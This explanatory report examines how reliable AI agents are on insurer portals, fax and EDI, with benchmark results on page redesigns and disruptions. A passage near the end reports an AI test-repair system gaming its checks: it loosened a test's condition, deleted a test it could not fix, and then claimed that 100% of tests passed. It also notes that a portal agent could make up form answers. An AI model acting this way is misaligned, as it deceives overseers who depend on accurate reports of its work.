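# Reliability of AI agents that work through web portals, fax and EDI

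## How AI agents use web portals, fax and EDI

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly observes a system, chooses an action and carries it out until a task is done. Organisations have begun to give agents clerical work that involves other organisations, such as ordering parts from a supplier or billing an insurer. Much of this work goes through web portals (websites with a login), fax lines and electronic data interchange (EDI), in which companies' computers exchange coded messages. These systems were built for people or for older software. The agent's operator doesn't control them, and they can change, stall or reject input without warning.

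For example, a doctor at a clinic in the United States might order an MRI scan of a patient's knee. The patient's insurer will pay only if it has approved the scan in advance, which is called prior authorization. The clinic's agent collects the diagnosis, the insurance number and the doctor's notes on six weeks of failed physiotherapy from the patient's record. It logs in to the insurer's website, fills in the request form and submits it. The insurer also wants the doctor's notes, so the agent faxes them. A few days later, the agent finds an approval number on the website and copies it into the record. After the scan, it sends the insurer a claim for payment by EDI. A mistake at one step can cause the whole process to fail, even if the other steps were done correctly. If the fax goes missing, the insurer may refuse the request despite a correctly completed form. It may also leave a claim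 unpaid because the approval number is missing, even though it approved the scan.

*HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) models a patient-record system, two insurer websites and a fax service. It is based on more than 100 hours of observed administrative work, during which hospital staff routinely moved information from one system to another.

### The three channels and who controls them

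A portal is a website where users log in to send requests to an organisation and get answers. The insurer, or a vendor that runs one site for several insurers, controls the layout, wording, required fields and session length, and can change any of them overnight. The clinic has an account but no control over the site. Portals also have obstacles for automated visitors, such as puzzles meant to tell people from programs and login codes sent to a phone.

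Fax transmits an image of a page over a telephone connection. Many offices now send and receive faxes through software, but the page still arrives as an image. The clinic prepares the page and runs or rents the sending service, carriers handle the call, and the insurer owns the receiving number and controls what happens to the image afterwards. Unlike a portal form, which can refuse a request that lacks an insurance number, a fax line accepts any page, even an illegible one. A person or program at the receiving end then has to work out which patient the page belongs to.

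EDI passes coded messages between computers, with no screen involved. The clinic's software puts every item in a prescribed place and sends the message to the insurer's computer, often through a clearinghouse, a company that relays such messages between many clinics and many insurers. In the United States, most of these messages follow a family of standards called X12, which numbers each message type. A health claim, for example, is an 837. The standards body sets the format, but the insurer decides which contents it will accept, and the clearinghouse may apply its own checks. Replies are also coded messages, and include acknowledgements, which report what happened to an earlier message. The agent usually enters the right data into the clinic's billing software and reads the replies. Purchasing and logistics also use X12, where an 850 is a purchase order and a 204 offers a load to a trucking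 company.

An agent would have an easier time with an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends another a structured request and gets a structured answer, but often there isn't one. Bedi and colleagues describe healthcare administration as work spread over legacy systems that lack API support, and OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) lists third-party dashboards, admin panels and form-heavy workflows among the work that is still done through browser pages with no public API. One reason is that insurers have to connect any API they offer to software that predates APIs. In CAQH's *FHIR + Interoperability Chartbook Module* (2025), a survey by an organisation that tracks administrative exchanges between US insurers and care providers, medical plans named technology and system integration as an obstacle more often than any other. Incentives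 probably play a part too, since the insurer pays for the API while much of the labour saved is the clinic's. In summer 2025, about 63% of the medical plans surveyed were still developing a prior authorization API, which a federal rule requires of affected insurers in 2027, according to CMS's *Electronic Prior Authorization*.

### What the agent sees and does

Where no API exists, the clinic can use a computer-use agent, which operates software through its screen by clicking, typing and scrolling, as a person would. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the basic loop. The operator's program sends the model a task, and the model returns one or more actions, such as a click at a certain position followed by typing. The program carries out those actions in order, captures the new screen and sends it to the model. This repeats until the model returns no further actions.

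The model acts on the portal only through a surrounding program, usually called a harness, which does the clicking. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Harnesses differ in how much they add to the loop. In the general scheme in Xu's *AI Agent Systems* (2026), the agent also retrieves relevant memory before it proposes an action, and a separate check validates the proposal before anything runs. For the clinic, such a check might block submission if the insurance number on the form doesn't match the one in the patient's record.

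At each step, the agent sees only part of the state of the systems it works with. Bedi and colleagues write this as $o_t = O(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the full state at step $t$ and $o_t$ is the observation the agent receives. On a live portal, for example, the agent cannot see the insurer's database. A page reading "Request received" is evidence of what the database contains, but it is sometimes wrong.

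The observation can take three forms, and the choice affects which mistakes are easy to make.

A model that works from a *screenshot*, a picture of the screen, has to find the control in the picture and name a position to click. Researchers call this step grounding, which means turning an intention such as "press Submit" into the actual control or screen position. For this reason, *UI-CUBE* (2025), a test suite for agents in business software, has mouse actions use pixel coordinates. Screenshots work with almost any program that has a display, but they show only what is currently visible. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent relying on them may have to scroll and take another screenshot before it can select a button further down the page.

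*Page code* is the structured representation that the browser builds from a website's source, known as the document object model (DOM). Browser Use, a widely used agent framework, reads pages this way. The code can be very long, and it can include controls that are off the screen, so an agent may detect a "Submit" button before scrolling to it. Anthropic reports that working through the DOM is fast but uses many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, while screenshots are slower but use fewer. Anthropic's browser agent is meant to choose the input that suits the task, such as extracted text for summarising a Wikipedia article or screenshots for shopping on Amazon.

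An *accessibility tree* is a text description of a page's controls, made for the screen readers that blind people use. It lists buttons, text boxes, links and headings with their roles and labels and leaves out most of the rest, so it is much shorter than the page's full code. WebSurfer, the browsing component of the multi-agent system Magentic-One, relies on it. The tree is less useful when the page is poorly labelled. If the insurer's developers drew the "Attach file" button as a paper clip without a label, the agent reads only "button" and misses the icon that a person would see. Many agents therefore combine two kinds of input.

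Businesses automated portals long before they had AI agents. Robotic process automation (RPA) uses scripts that repeat a fixed sequence of clicks and keystrokes. The script finds each control by a selector, a rule such as "the button with the identifier submit-request" or "the third field from the top". It costs little to run, and an auditor can read it line by line. If the insurer renames the button's identifier, the script stops. If the insurer adds a field near the top of the form, the script may carry on and type the diagnosis into the wrong box. An AI agent interprets the page afresh on each visit, so it may well recognise "Send request" as the old "Submit". However, it is less repeatable than a script, because a model can act differently on two visits to an identical page.

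### How much work still runs outside EDI

The best regular figures for American healthcare come from the annual CAQH Index, whose 2025 edition draws on more than 600 provider organisations and health plans. The Index sorts transactions into three modes, which CAQH (2024) defines in its questionnaire for dental practices. "Fully electronic" means an automated exchange from the practice's own software, in the federally prescribed standard, without logging in to a portal. "Partially electronic" covers portals, automated telephone menus and direct messaging. "Manual" means paper, phone, fax, email or mail. By these definitions, the MRI request typed into the insurer's portal is partially electronic whether a clerk or an AI agent types it, and the faxed notes are manual even if software sent them.

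CAQH (2025) gives these fully electronic shares for medical plans:

| Step in the MRI example | X12 message | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization request | 278 | 31% | 35% | 40% |
| Clinical notes (attachments) | 275 | 29% | 32% | 24% |
| Claim | 837 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Question about a claim's status | 276/277 | 74% | 80% | 81% |

The clinic's claim therefore takes a route that nearly everyone uses, while its approval request and notes will probably pass through a portal, a fax machine or a telephone. A standard message for prior authorization, the 278, exists, so the lack of a format doesn't explain why 60% of requests go through portals or manual channels. How that 60% divides between the two is less certain. In a 2024 survey by AHIP, the insurers' trade association, 45% of requests for medical services came by phone, fax or mail (AHIP,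 2025), but the survey covered a different set of plans, so subtracting its 45% from the 60% wouldn't give a reliable share for portals.

The fall in attachments from 32% to 24% may also partly reflect a one-time disruption rather than a trend. Each edition describes the year before the one in its title (the 2024 questionnaire asked about calendar year 2023), so the 2025 edition covers 2024, when a ransomware attack disabled Change Healthcare, a large clearinghouse. CAQH reports that staff submitted claims and exchanged supporting documents manually during the outages. EDI depends on companies that neither the clinic nor the insurer runs, and when one of them fails, the work goes back to portals and fax.

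### Reliability as distinct from capability

An agent that has completed the MRI request once is capable of the task, but the clinic needs to know how often it will succeed next month, including when conditions are poor or the form is unfamiliar. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define reliability as dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, backed by evidence. They argue that average accuracy on a benchmark measures only capability. If the agent can't find the physiotherapy notes and hands the case to a member of staff, a benchmark that scores completed requests would count this as a failure, but Pan and colleagues would count it as reliable behaviour.

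*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions vary, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limits on the harm a failure does. All four are separate from capability, so an agent with modest capabilities can be highly reliable within a narrow range of work.

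Two measures of success over repeated attempts are common in this field. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent completes a request 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@3 is $1 - 0.4^3$, about 94%, and its pass^3 is $0.6^3$, about 22%.

Pass@k came from code generation, where a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for jobs in which every customer expects a correct result. The clinic's work is of the second type, because three attempts at one MRI request could leave three requests in the insurer's queue. High volumes make this standard hard to meet. An agent with a 99% success rate has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 independent requests without a failure.

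*Beyond pass@1* (2026) states that $p^k$ gives the chance of $k$ successes in a row when attempts are independent and share the same success probability $p$. An average over different tasks can hide how consistently an agent succeeds on each one. For example, one agent might succeed 60% of the time on every insurer's portal, while another always succeeds on six portals out of ten and always fails on the other four. Both average 60%, but the first has a pass^3 of 22% and the second has a pass^3 of 60%. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish these cases with a consistency score, which averages $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ across tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate on each task. The first agent scores 0.04 and the second scores 1. The clinic would much prefer the second agent because staff can handle the four portals where it always fails.

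To estimate the two measures from $n$ recorded runs with $c$ successes, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

These formulas calculate what would happen if someone drew $k$ of the recorded runs at random. With six successes in ten runs and $k = 3$, they yield 97% and 17%, which differ slightly from the theoretical values because ten runs are a small sample. They also assume that earlier attempts leave the outside system unchanged for later ones. Resetting a test environment between attempts can guarantee this, but on a live portal the second attempt may trigger a warning that a request for this patient already exists.

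### Interface drift and unexpected states

Agents face two kinds of disruption in portals, and each calls for a different response. *Interface drift* is a lasting change in a system's layout, wording, fields, rules or steps. For example, an insurer might rename "Member ID" to "Subscriber number", split one page into two, or start requiring proof of physiotherapy before it will consider a knee scan. A new requirement like this may not change how the screen looks. An *unexpected state* is a temporary condition outside the planned path, such as an expired session, an error page or a maintenance notice that covers the form.

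Pan and colleagues put timeouts and interface changes into a single failure category, and the two can look alike to an agent. If the "Submit" button is missing, the page may still be loading or the insurer may have moved the button. Waiting and reloading will fix only the first problem. An interface change also affects every later request until the agent adapts or someone updates its instructions, so a button that is missing for twenty patients, rather than just one, points to an interface change.

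Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction in their tests of software tools. They measure robustness to faults, such as timeouts and malformed responses, separately from robustness to a changed environment, such as reordered fields or new date formats. Each score is the agent's success rate under the disturbance divided by its ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of requests normally and 60% when sessions expire at random would score 0.75 for faults, but that score would do little to predict how it copes with a redesigned form. According to Pan and colleagues, test evidence stays valid only while the operating conditions remain materially the same, so an insurer that redesigns its portal can invalidate the clinic's test results even if the clinic has changed nothing.

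## Finding the right control after a page has changed

Before the clinic's software can send the MRI request, it has to find the "Submit" button on the insurer's portal. A person usually finds it even after a redesign, but software may stop or click the wrong thing, depending on how it identifies the button.

### Three ways to find one button

In the page's code, the button might appear as `<button id="submit-request">Submit</button>`, several levels deep inside other elements.

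An RPA script finds a control by a stored selector. Scripts that click through a website to test it use the same technique, and most research on broken selectors concerns these tests. Selenium, a popular browser-automation tool, offers eight kinds of selector, according to *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (Nass, Alégroth and colleagues, 2022). They include the element's identifier, the text of a link, and the XPath, which is a route through the nested elements such as "third block, then first button". Selenium takes the first element that matches. If nothing matches, the script stops with an error.

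An agent that reads page code doesn't need a stored selector because at each step it receives a fresh list of the page's controls, numbered by the harness. The model picks the entry whose meaning fits what it is trying to do. For example, it might read "[42] button 'Submit'" and reply with an instruction to click 42.

An agent that reads a screenshot returns a position, such as 640 pixels across and 712 down. In a hybrid method called Set-of-Marks, the harness draws numbered boxes over the controls in the screenshot, and the model returns the number of a box instead of a position.

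Suppose the insurer now changes one thing at a time:

| Change | RPA selector | Agent reading page code | Agent reading a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier: "submit-request" becomes "btn-7" | Breaks if it uses the identifier | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Label: "Submit" becomes "Send request" | Breaks if it uses the text | Usually recognises the new label | Usually recognises the new label |
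| Position: the button moves down the page | Breaks or finds another element if it uses position | Usually unaffected | May have to scroll first |
| Previous step: a review page now comes first | Breaks whatever it uses | Has to work out the new step | Has to work out the new step |

Position is the riskiest basis for a selector. Nass and colleagues show two versions of YouTube's homepage, with "History" third in the menu in the old version and fifth in the new one. A script that opened "History" by clicking the third item would open the wrong page in the new version without raising an error.

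Agents have their clearest advantage over scripts in using labels, but they can also trust a label too much. In *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, Zecchini (2026) gave two buttons misleading accessibility labels, the hidden text that screen readers read aloud. One agent, asked to save a document, clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs. A sighted person or an agent working only from a screenshot would have had no trouble. An insurer's developer could create the same problem by copying a button and forgetting to update its hidden label.

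After a change to the previous step, such as an added review page, no selector can find the button because it isn't on the page when the script looks for it. An agent might be able to read the review page and click "Continue".

### Earlier attempts to repair selectors

Test engineers worked on this problem well before AI agents existed. *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Tonella, 2016) classified 1,065 breakages across 453 versions of popular web applications. *WATERFALL* (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco, 2016) tried to repair recorded tests automatically by stepping through the smaller versions between releases, whereas earlier tools compared one release with the next. A company testing its own software has those intermediate versions, but the clinic sees only the live version of the portal.

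Later methods needed less history. One stores several selectors for each element and chooses among their results by vote. Similo, developed by Nass and colleagues, stores many properties of the original element, such as its text, identifier and position, and picks the element on the new page with the highest weighted similarity score. They tested it against other methods on 598 elements from 40 of the most popular websites, looking for each element in a newer version of its site. Full XPaths failed to find 79% of the elements, identifier-based paths 59%, and ROBULA+, an algorithm that writes short, robust paths, 35%. Voting failed to find 24%, even though the researchers counted it as successful whenever any one of its selectors was right. Similo failed to find 12%.

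*Improving web element localization by using a large language model* (2023) applied language models to the same matching problem. Commercial testing products such as Ranorex could already adapt their selectors to new versions of an application.

Finding the element is only part of the problem on live sites. In *Who's to Blame?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) turned tasks that people had recorded on real websites into scripts and ran them on the current versions of 120 sites in late 2024. They repaired the scripts that failed, but 81.7% of those broke again within six months, mostly for similar reasons. Some of the causes had little to do with redesigns. On the travel site Agoda, a script that chooses the ages of two children can find "7 years old" in the first child's menu while that menu is still closing, and the option disappears before the script can click it. Insurers may redesign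 their portals less often than travel sites and shops do, so the 81.7% probably overstates how quickly the clinic's scripts would fail. Portals with similar menus would still have the same timing problem.

### TimeWarp: the same sites in six designs

To test agents on redesigns, researchers need two versions of a site that differ only in design. On live websites, the content changes too. Ishmam and Marino (2026) therefore built three websites for *TIMEWARP*: an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Each has six interchangeable front ends over the same data. Versions 1 and 2 imitate the early web, version 5 imitates the current web, with icons and pop-up advertisements, and versions 3 and 4 imitate the years between. Version 6 is a minimal design. They wrote 231 goals, such as finding a product under a certain price or comparing two news articles, and set each one in all six versions, which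 makes 1,386 tasks.

The versions differ in more than colours and fonts. The oldest version of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page, and several models never found it. On the current version of the news site, a visitor has to click a magnifying-glass icon before the search box appears, which is the same kind of change as the insurer's new review page.

Ishmam and Marino tested only open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, because they also wanted to train them. These are small models, and their success rates are low throughout, while people completed 97.1% of the tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, before any training on the benchmark:

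| Model and input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, Set-of-Marks | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B, Set-of-Marks | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
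| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshot | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-3 4B, accessibility tree | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |

With Set-of-Marks, Qwen-3 VL 8B did eight times better on version 4 than on version 1. The same model varied by only 7 or 8 points when it read text, so most of the difference comes from the picture rather than the model. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a site's appearance has changed more over the years than its underlying code. Results with plain screenshots varied less, but they had almost no room to drop, because Gemma-3 12B did poorly on every version and Qwen-3 VL 8B succeeded on fewer than 1% of tasks. Reading text didn't guarantee stable results either, since version 5, the one most like today's web, was among the two hardest for all three models to read that way.

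#### Training on one version

A company that trains an agent on the current portal might expect it to do at least as well as an untrained one after a redesign. In TimeWarp it often did worse. The table shows Qwen-3 4B, reading the accessibility tree, after training on different versions:

| Training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
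| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 raised the model's score by one point on that version and lowered it by nine on version 5. The effect worsened steadily from version 1 to version 5, as the designs became less like the one the model had trained on. After training on five versions, the model scored 29.7% on the sixth, which it had never seen, compared with 23.0% without training.

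The obstacle to training on many versions is the cost of examples. A recording of someone using one version is useless for another, because the clicks differ. Ishmam and Marino's solution, TimeTraj, records a plan instead:

1. Several AI models draft a plan for reaching the goal, given the correct answer.
2. A person refines the plan while using one version of the site, adding checkpoints but nothing specific to that version.
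3. A stronger model, GPT-5, follows the plan on all six versions and produces a separate recording for each.
4. An automatic judge discards the recordings that end in a wrong answer.

After a person refined its plans, GPT-5 produced usable recordings for 757 of 768 training tasks. Without that refinement, it succeeded on only 60–70% of a smaller set. Refining a plan took a person 27 seconds, compared with nearly two minutes to make a recording by hand, and each plan had to be refined only once for all six versions.

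The smaller model then learned to imitate these recordings. Standard training copies only the actions, such as "click 42". The researchers' variant also copies GPT-5's written reasoning, plan and notes on what it has found so far. This raised Qwen-3 4B's average score across all six versions from 20.4% to 37.7%, and Llama-3.1 8B's from 0.7% to 27.0%. The written reasoning and notes were essential. When Qwen-3 4B trained on all six versions but copied only the actions, it scored 18.5%, slightly worse than with no training.

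Ishmam and Marino also counted "flips", goals that an agent solved in at least one version and failed in at least one other. Training lowered the share of goals that flipped from 75% to 64% for Qwen-3 4B. Chance can produce flips too, although Ishmam and Marino attribute them to the versions. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would flip on 97% of goals across six identical sites.

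For the clinic, how much scores vary between page designs matters more than the scores themselves. Larger models would surely score higher, but TimeWarp doesn't show whether their scores would also vary less. GPT-5's near-perfect record doesn't answer this, because it had a human-checked plan and the expected answer. The benchmark also has no long forms or logins, and the paper lists healthcare portals as a desired addition.

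### Which controls defeat agents

A redesign may also replace a control with a different kind. For instance, the insurer might replace the text box for the scan date with a pop-up calendar. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests such controls one at a time. It includes 97 types of control and 2,910 short tasks, such as filtering one of three similar tables. A program checks the final state of the page, so a date that the agent selected but never confirmed doesn't count. People averaged 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task.

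Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass rate, completing 95.2% of tasks with Browser Use, which supplied page code as well as screenshots. With screenshots alone it passed 85.4%. GPT-5 mini's pass rate fell much further, from 83.1% with an accessibility tree to 48.9% with screenshots alone. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with screenshots alone (83.8%) than with the tree (81.5%). Newer models have since replaced these, and the researchers note that the models tested may perform better with their makers' own computer-use tools.

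Some of the hardest controls were ones that people find trivial. These are pass rates averaged over six models and all types of input:

| Control | Agents' pass rate | Steps a person took |
|---|---|---|
| Table columns resized by dragging | 24.4% | 1.7 |
| Slider with two handles | 39.9% | 1.9 |
| Rich-text editor | 40.7% | 4.9 |
| Picker for a range of dates and times | 48.9% | 10.5 |
| Browser's built-in drop-down list | 53.1% | 1.4 |
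| Feed that loads more items on scrolling | 53.3% | 4.3 |

Sliders and draggable columns are rare on insurance forms, but drop-down lists and date pickers are very common. Across all date and time controls, agents passed 83.4% of tasks with Browser Use and 59.4% with screenshots alone. Nested menus were moderately difficult compared with other controls. Agents could usually find the right item in right-click menus but had trouble controlling the menu once it was open.

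Guan and colleagues also sorted 8,864 failed attempts by cause. In about 20%, the agent found the right slider or meter but couldn't set it to the right value. In another 20%, it lost a temporary state, such as an open calendar, before finishing. It left out a final "Apply" or "Save" in 12% and acted on the wrong item or the wrong one of several similar controls in 11%. More than half of the failed attempts ended with the agent repeating the same action, which the researchers treat as a symptom of already being stuck for another reason.

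These failures add up over a long form. If a request involves five difficult controls, and the agent handles each correctly 80% of the time with independent errors, it will get all five right about 33% of the time.

A redesign can make a page harder for an agent to use even if it keeps every control. On moderately cluttered pages, the average pass rate dropped by 14.3 points with screenshots alone, but by 0.2 points with the accessibility tree. GPT-5.4 did better with screenshots on clean pages (86.1% against 81.6%) and better with the tree on moderately cluttered ones (82.3% against 72.6%). So if the insurer adds banners and side panels to its portal, the input the clinic chose after testing may no longer be the better one.

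### Screens that differ from one user to the next

Pages can also vary without any redesign. Two clinics that log in to the same portal on the same day will see different patients, messages and recent requests. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, October 2026) tested how this kind of variation affects agents using phone apps. The researchers created ten fictional users with different interests and filled simulated versions of ten apps, including Spotify, Reddit and WeChat, with content to match, while keeping the apps' structure the same. Six open models then attempted the same 120 kinds of task for each user.

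On average, the agents completed 50.0% of the tasks. The rate ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across users, though part of that gap may be chance. Depending on the model, agents completed between 16.7% and 25.8% of the tasks for all ten users. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, that would happen for only about one task in a thousand, so the agents must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

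Park and colleagues also found that agents completed about 12 percentage points fewer of the steps within each task on screens whose content depended on the user than on screens that were the same for everyone. The type of screen may explain some of this gap, because the shared screens mostly held navigation buttons, while the personal ones held lists, which may be harder to search. Agents often chose a similar-looking item when they should have kept scrolling until the right one appeared. On a portal, the equivalent would be opening the record of the first "Maria Garcia" in a list when the right one is further down.

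Training on examples from other users raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it completed for all ten users fell slightly, from 22.5% to 20.0%. A second training stage, RePAIR, runs the same task for two users and rewards the attempts that get further than the others on the personal screens. It raised the success rate to 64.5% and the share completed for all ten users to 27.5%, on users the model had not trained on. Adding more users to the training set also helped. As in TimeWarp, variety in training improved performance on screens the agent had never seen.

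### Do agents "self-heal"?

Vendors often describe automation that survives a redesign as "self-healing". In testing tools, the term means only that the software detects a broken selector while the script is running and replaces it. For AI agents, it means more broadly that the agent should keep working after a redesign without anyone repairing it.

There is some evidence that language models can cope with changed pages. In TimeWarp, the best untrained model, Qwen-3 4B Thinking, scored between 26% and 32% on all six designs when it read page code, with no repairs between designs. Zhang and colleagues found that language models could fix a substantial portion of broken test scripts when given a screenshot, the code and the error message, although the harder cases still needed a person. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance*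 (2026) reports that an agent that looks for "the primary action button in the checkout form" instead of a fixed identifier recovered from 67% of the errors that would have stopped a script. However, it tested relatively modern applications.

An agent can appear to repair a step without fixing the problem. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) studied a system of AI agents that wrote, ran and repaired tests for a large business application, over 300 runs in 126 days. The system got the tests to pass in seven of ten groups, after an average of 4.4 rounds of repair. But in one case, a test had required a value to equal 5, and the system rewrote it to accept almost any value. In another, it deleted a test that it couldn't fix and reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed. Lee attributes this to the system having no record of what each test was for, so it aimed for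 a pass. This was a single prototype, and its numbers may not carry over to other systems. But a portal agent whose only goal is to reach the confirmation page has the same incentive. If a redesigned form requires an answer that isn't in the patient's record, the agent can get past it by making one up.

The claim is weakest when the layout stays the same and the meaning changes. Suppose the insurer's form has a field called "Provider number", where the clinic has always entered the number of the doctor who ordered the scan. The insurer then announces in a bulletin to clinics that the field should now identify the imaging centre that will perform the scan. The field keeps its identifier, label and position. An RPA script finds it, Similo would score it as a perfect match, and an AI agent recognises it at once. With any of the three, the doctor's number still goes into the field. The form accepts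 it because both numbers have ten digits, and the clinic may learn of the mistake only when the insurer refuses to pay.

None of these experiments measured how often agents notice such a change. Nass and colleagues looked for elements that existed in both versions of a page. Ishmam and Marino kept the tasks and data the same across versions so that any difference in success came from the design. These results are evidence about finding controls, so a vendor can't use them to show that an agent will notice a new rule.

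Nass and colleagues wanted test scripts to tolerate minor changes but fail when a change needs investigation, and the same standard would suit a portal agent. Lee concludes that a person should approve any change to what a test checks. By analogy, the clinic could let its agent find a moved "Submit" button without help, but have it stop when the wording, options or help text of a required field differ from a saved copy. This would catch a renamed field but not the new meaning of "Provider number", because nothing on the page has changed. Someone at the clinic would still have to read the insurer's bulletins and update the agent's instructions.

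## Pop-ups, failed clicks and other unexpected states

Unexpected states such as an expired session can disrupt the clinic's agent even if the insurer never redesigns its portal. A person deals with most of them in seconds, but an agent has to notice that something is wrong, get past it, and resume the task at the right point.

### What a disturbance can affect

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each step of an agent's work into three stages: the agent perceives the page, the agent selects an action, and the website carries it out. A disturbance can occur at any stage.

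| Stage | What goes wrong | Example on the insurer's portal |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent can't see the page properly | A maintenance notice covers the insurance number field |
| Action selection | A familiar action has a different meaning | While the insurer's database is offline, "Submit" only saves a draft |
| Execution | The action has no effect | The agent clicks "Submit" after the session has expired, and the server ignores it |

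Each case needs a different response. If a notice covers a field, the agent should close the notice or scroll. If "Submit" only saves a draft, clicking it again will only save another, so the agent has to reread the page and work out what has changed. If a click had no effect, repeating it may be enough, but before repeating "Submit" the agent should check that the request didn't go through. The last two cases can look identical because the form may stay on the screen in both.

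Some events affect more than one stage. A pop-up, for example, hides the form and blocks clicks on it. Bai and colleagues class pop-ups as execution problems, whereas *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes a cookie banner as a visual problem. Scores for categories with similar names therefore can't be compared directly between benchmarks.

### Eight models and six disturbances

Bai and colleagues built ten websites, including a shop, an email service and a calendar, and wrote 149 tasks for them. They ran every task in a clean setting and in six others, each with one kind of disturbance:

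- *Code noise* fills the page code with broken-up text, hidden elements and decoys.
- *Layout chaos* changes text sizes, rotates elements and moves them around.
- *Failure* makes each click or text entry fail with a probability of 0.35.
- *Pop-ups* interrupt the task with windows whose wording and buttons vary.
- *Double click, announced* makes some controls respond only to a double click, and a notice on the page explains this.
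- *Double click, silent* makes the same change without a notice. A single click only highlights the control.

That makes 1,043 tests per model. The models received the page code, the current and two previous screenshots, and a full history of their actions, and they had up to 100 steps. After every action, a script checked whether the agent had reached a checkpoint, such as opening the right page or completing a form correctly. The scores below are percentages of checkpoints passed, so an agent could earn partial credit without finishing a task.

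| Model | Clean | Code noise | Layout chaos | Failure | Pop-ups | Double click, announced | Double click, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 57.9 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 50.3 | 38.3 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 55.2 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 39.4 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 45.2 | 31.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 39.8 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
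| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 51.5 | 41.6 | 47.7 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7 | 49.2 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 40.9 | 26.5 | 24.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | 42.1 | 38.3 | 40.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 38.5 | 39.7 | 38.5 | 26.0 | 24.1 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every disturbance lowered every model's score. Code noise had the smallest effect, lowering scores by about 4 points on average, and pop-ups lowered them by about 11. The silent double click lowered them by about 28 points, or half of the average clean score. Announcing the change helped Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 10 points, but GLM-4.6V hardly benefited.

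Newer models have since replaced all of these, and scores might well be higher now. But o4-mini beat the more recent GPT-5.2 in every setting, so the table gives little reason to assume that each new model performs better than the last.

The human participants, computer science graduate students, averaged 7.0 steps per task in the clean setting and 10.3 when actions failed at random. Repeating each failed action until it works should turn seven actions into about $7 / 0.65 \approx 10.8$ attempts, so they seem to have done little more than retry. GPT-5.2 used 66 steps per task even in the clean setting. With the silent double click it averaged 95.7, so most of its runs must have ended at or near the limit of 100.

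### Repeating an action that cannot work

Many of those extra steps were repeats. Bai and colleagues counted the runs in which an agent performed exactly the same action, with the same parameters, at least twice in a row:

| Setting | Runs with a repeat | Longest streak |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.4% | 54 |
| Failure | 83.2% | 28 |
| Double click, announced | 96.6% | 65 |
| Double click, silent | 96.0% | 92 |

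When clicks fail at random, the agent should try again. In the double-click settings, repeating a single click doesn't help, because it will never open an affected control. The agent can tell the two situations apart by counting failures. With a failure probability of 0.35, three failures in a row happen by chance about 4% of the time, and five in a row about 0.5% of the time. After four or five identical attempts, an agent should conclude that the cause isn't chance and try something else, but one agent took the same action 92 times.

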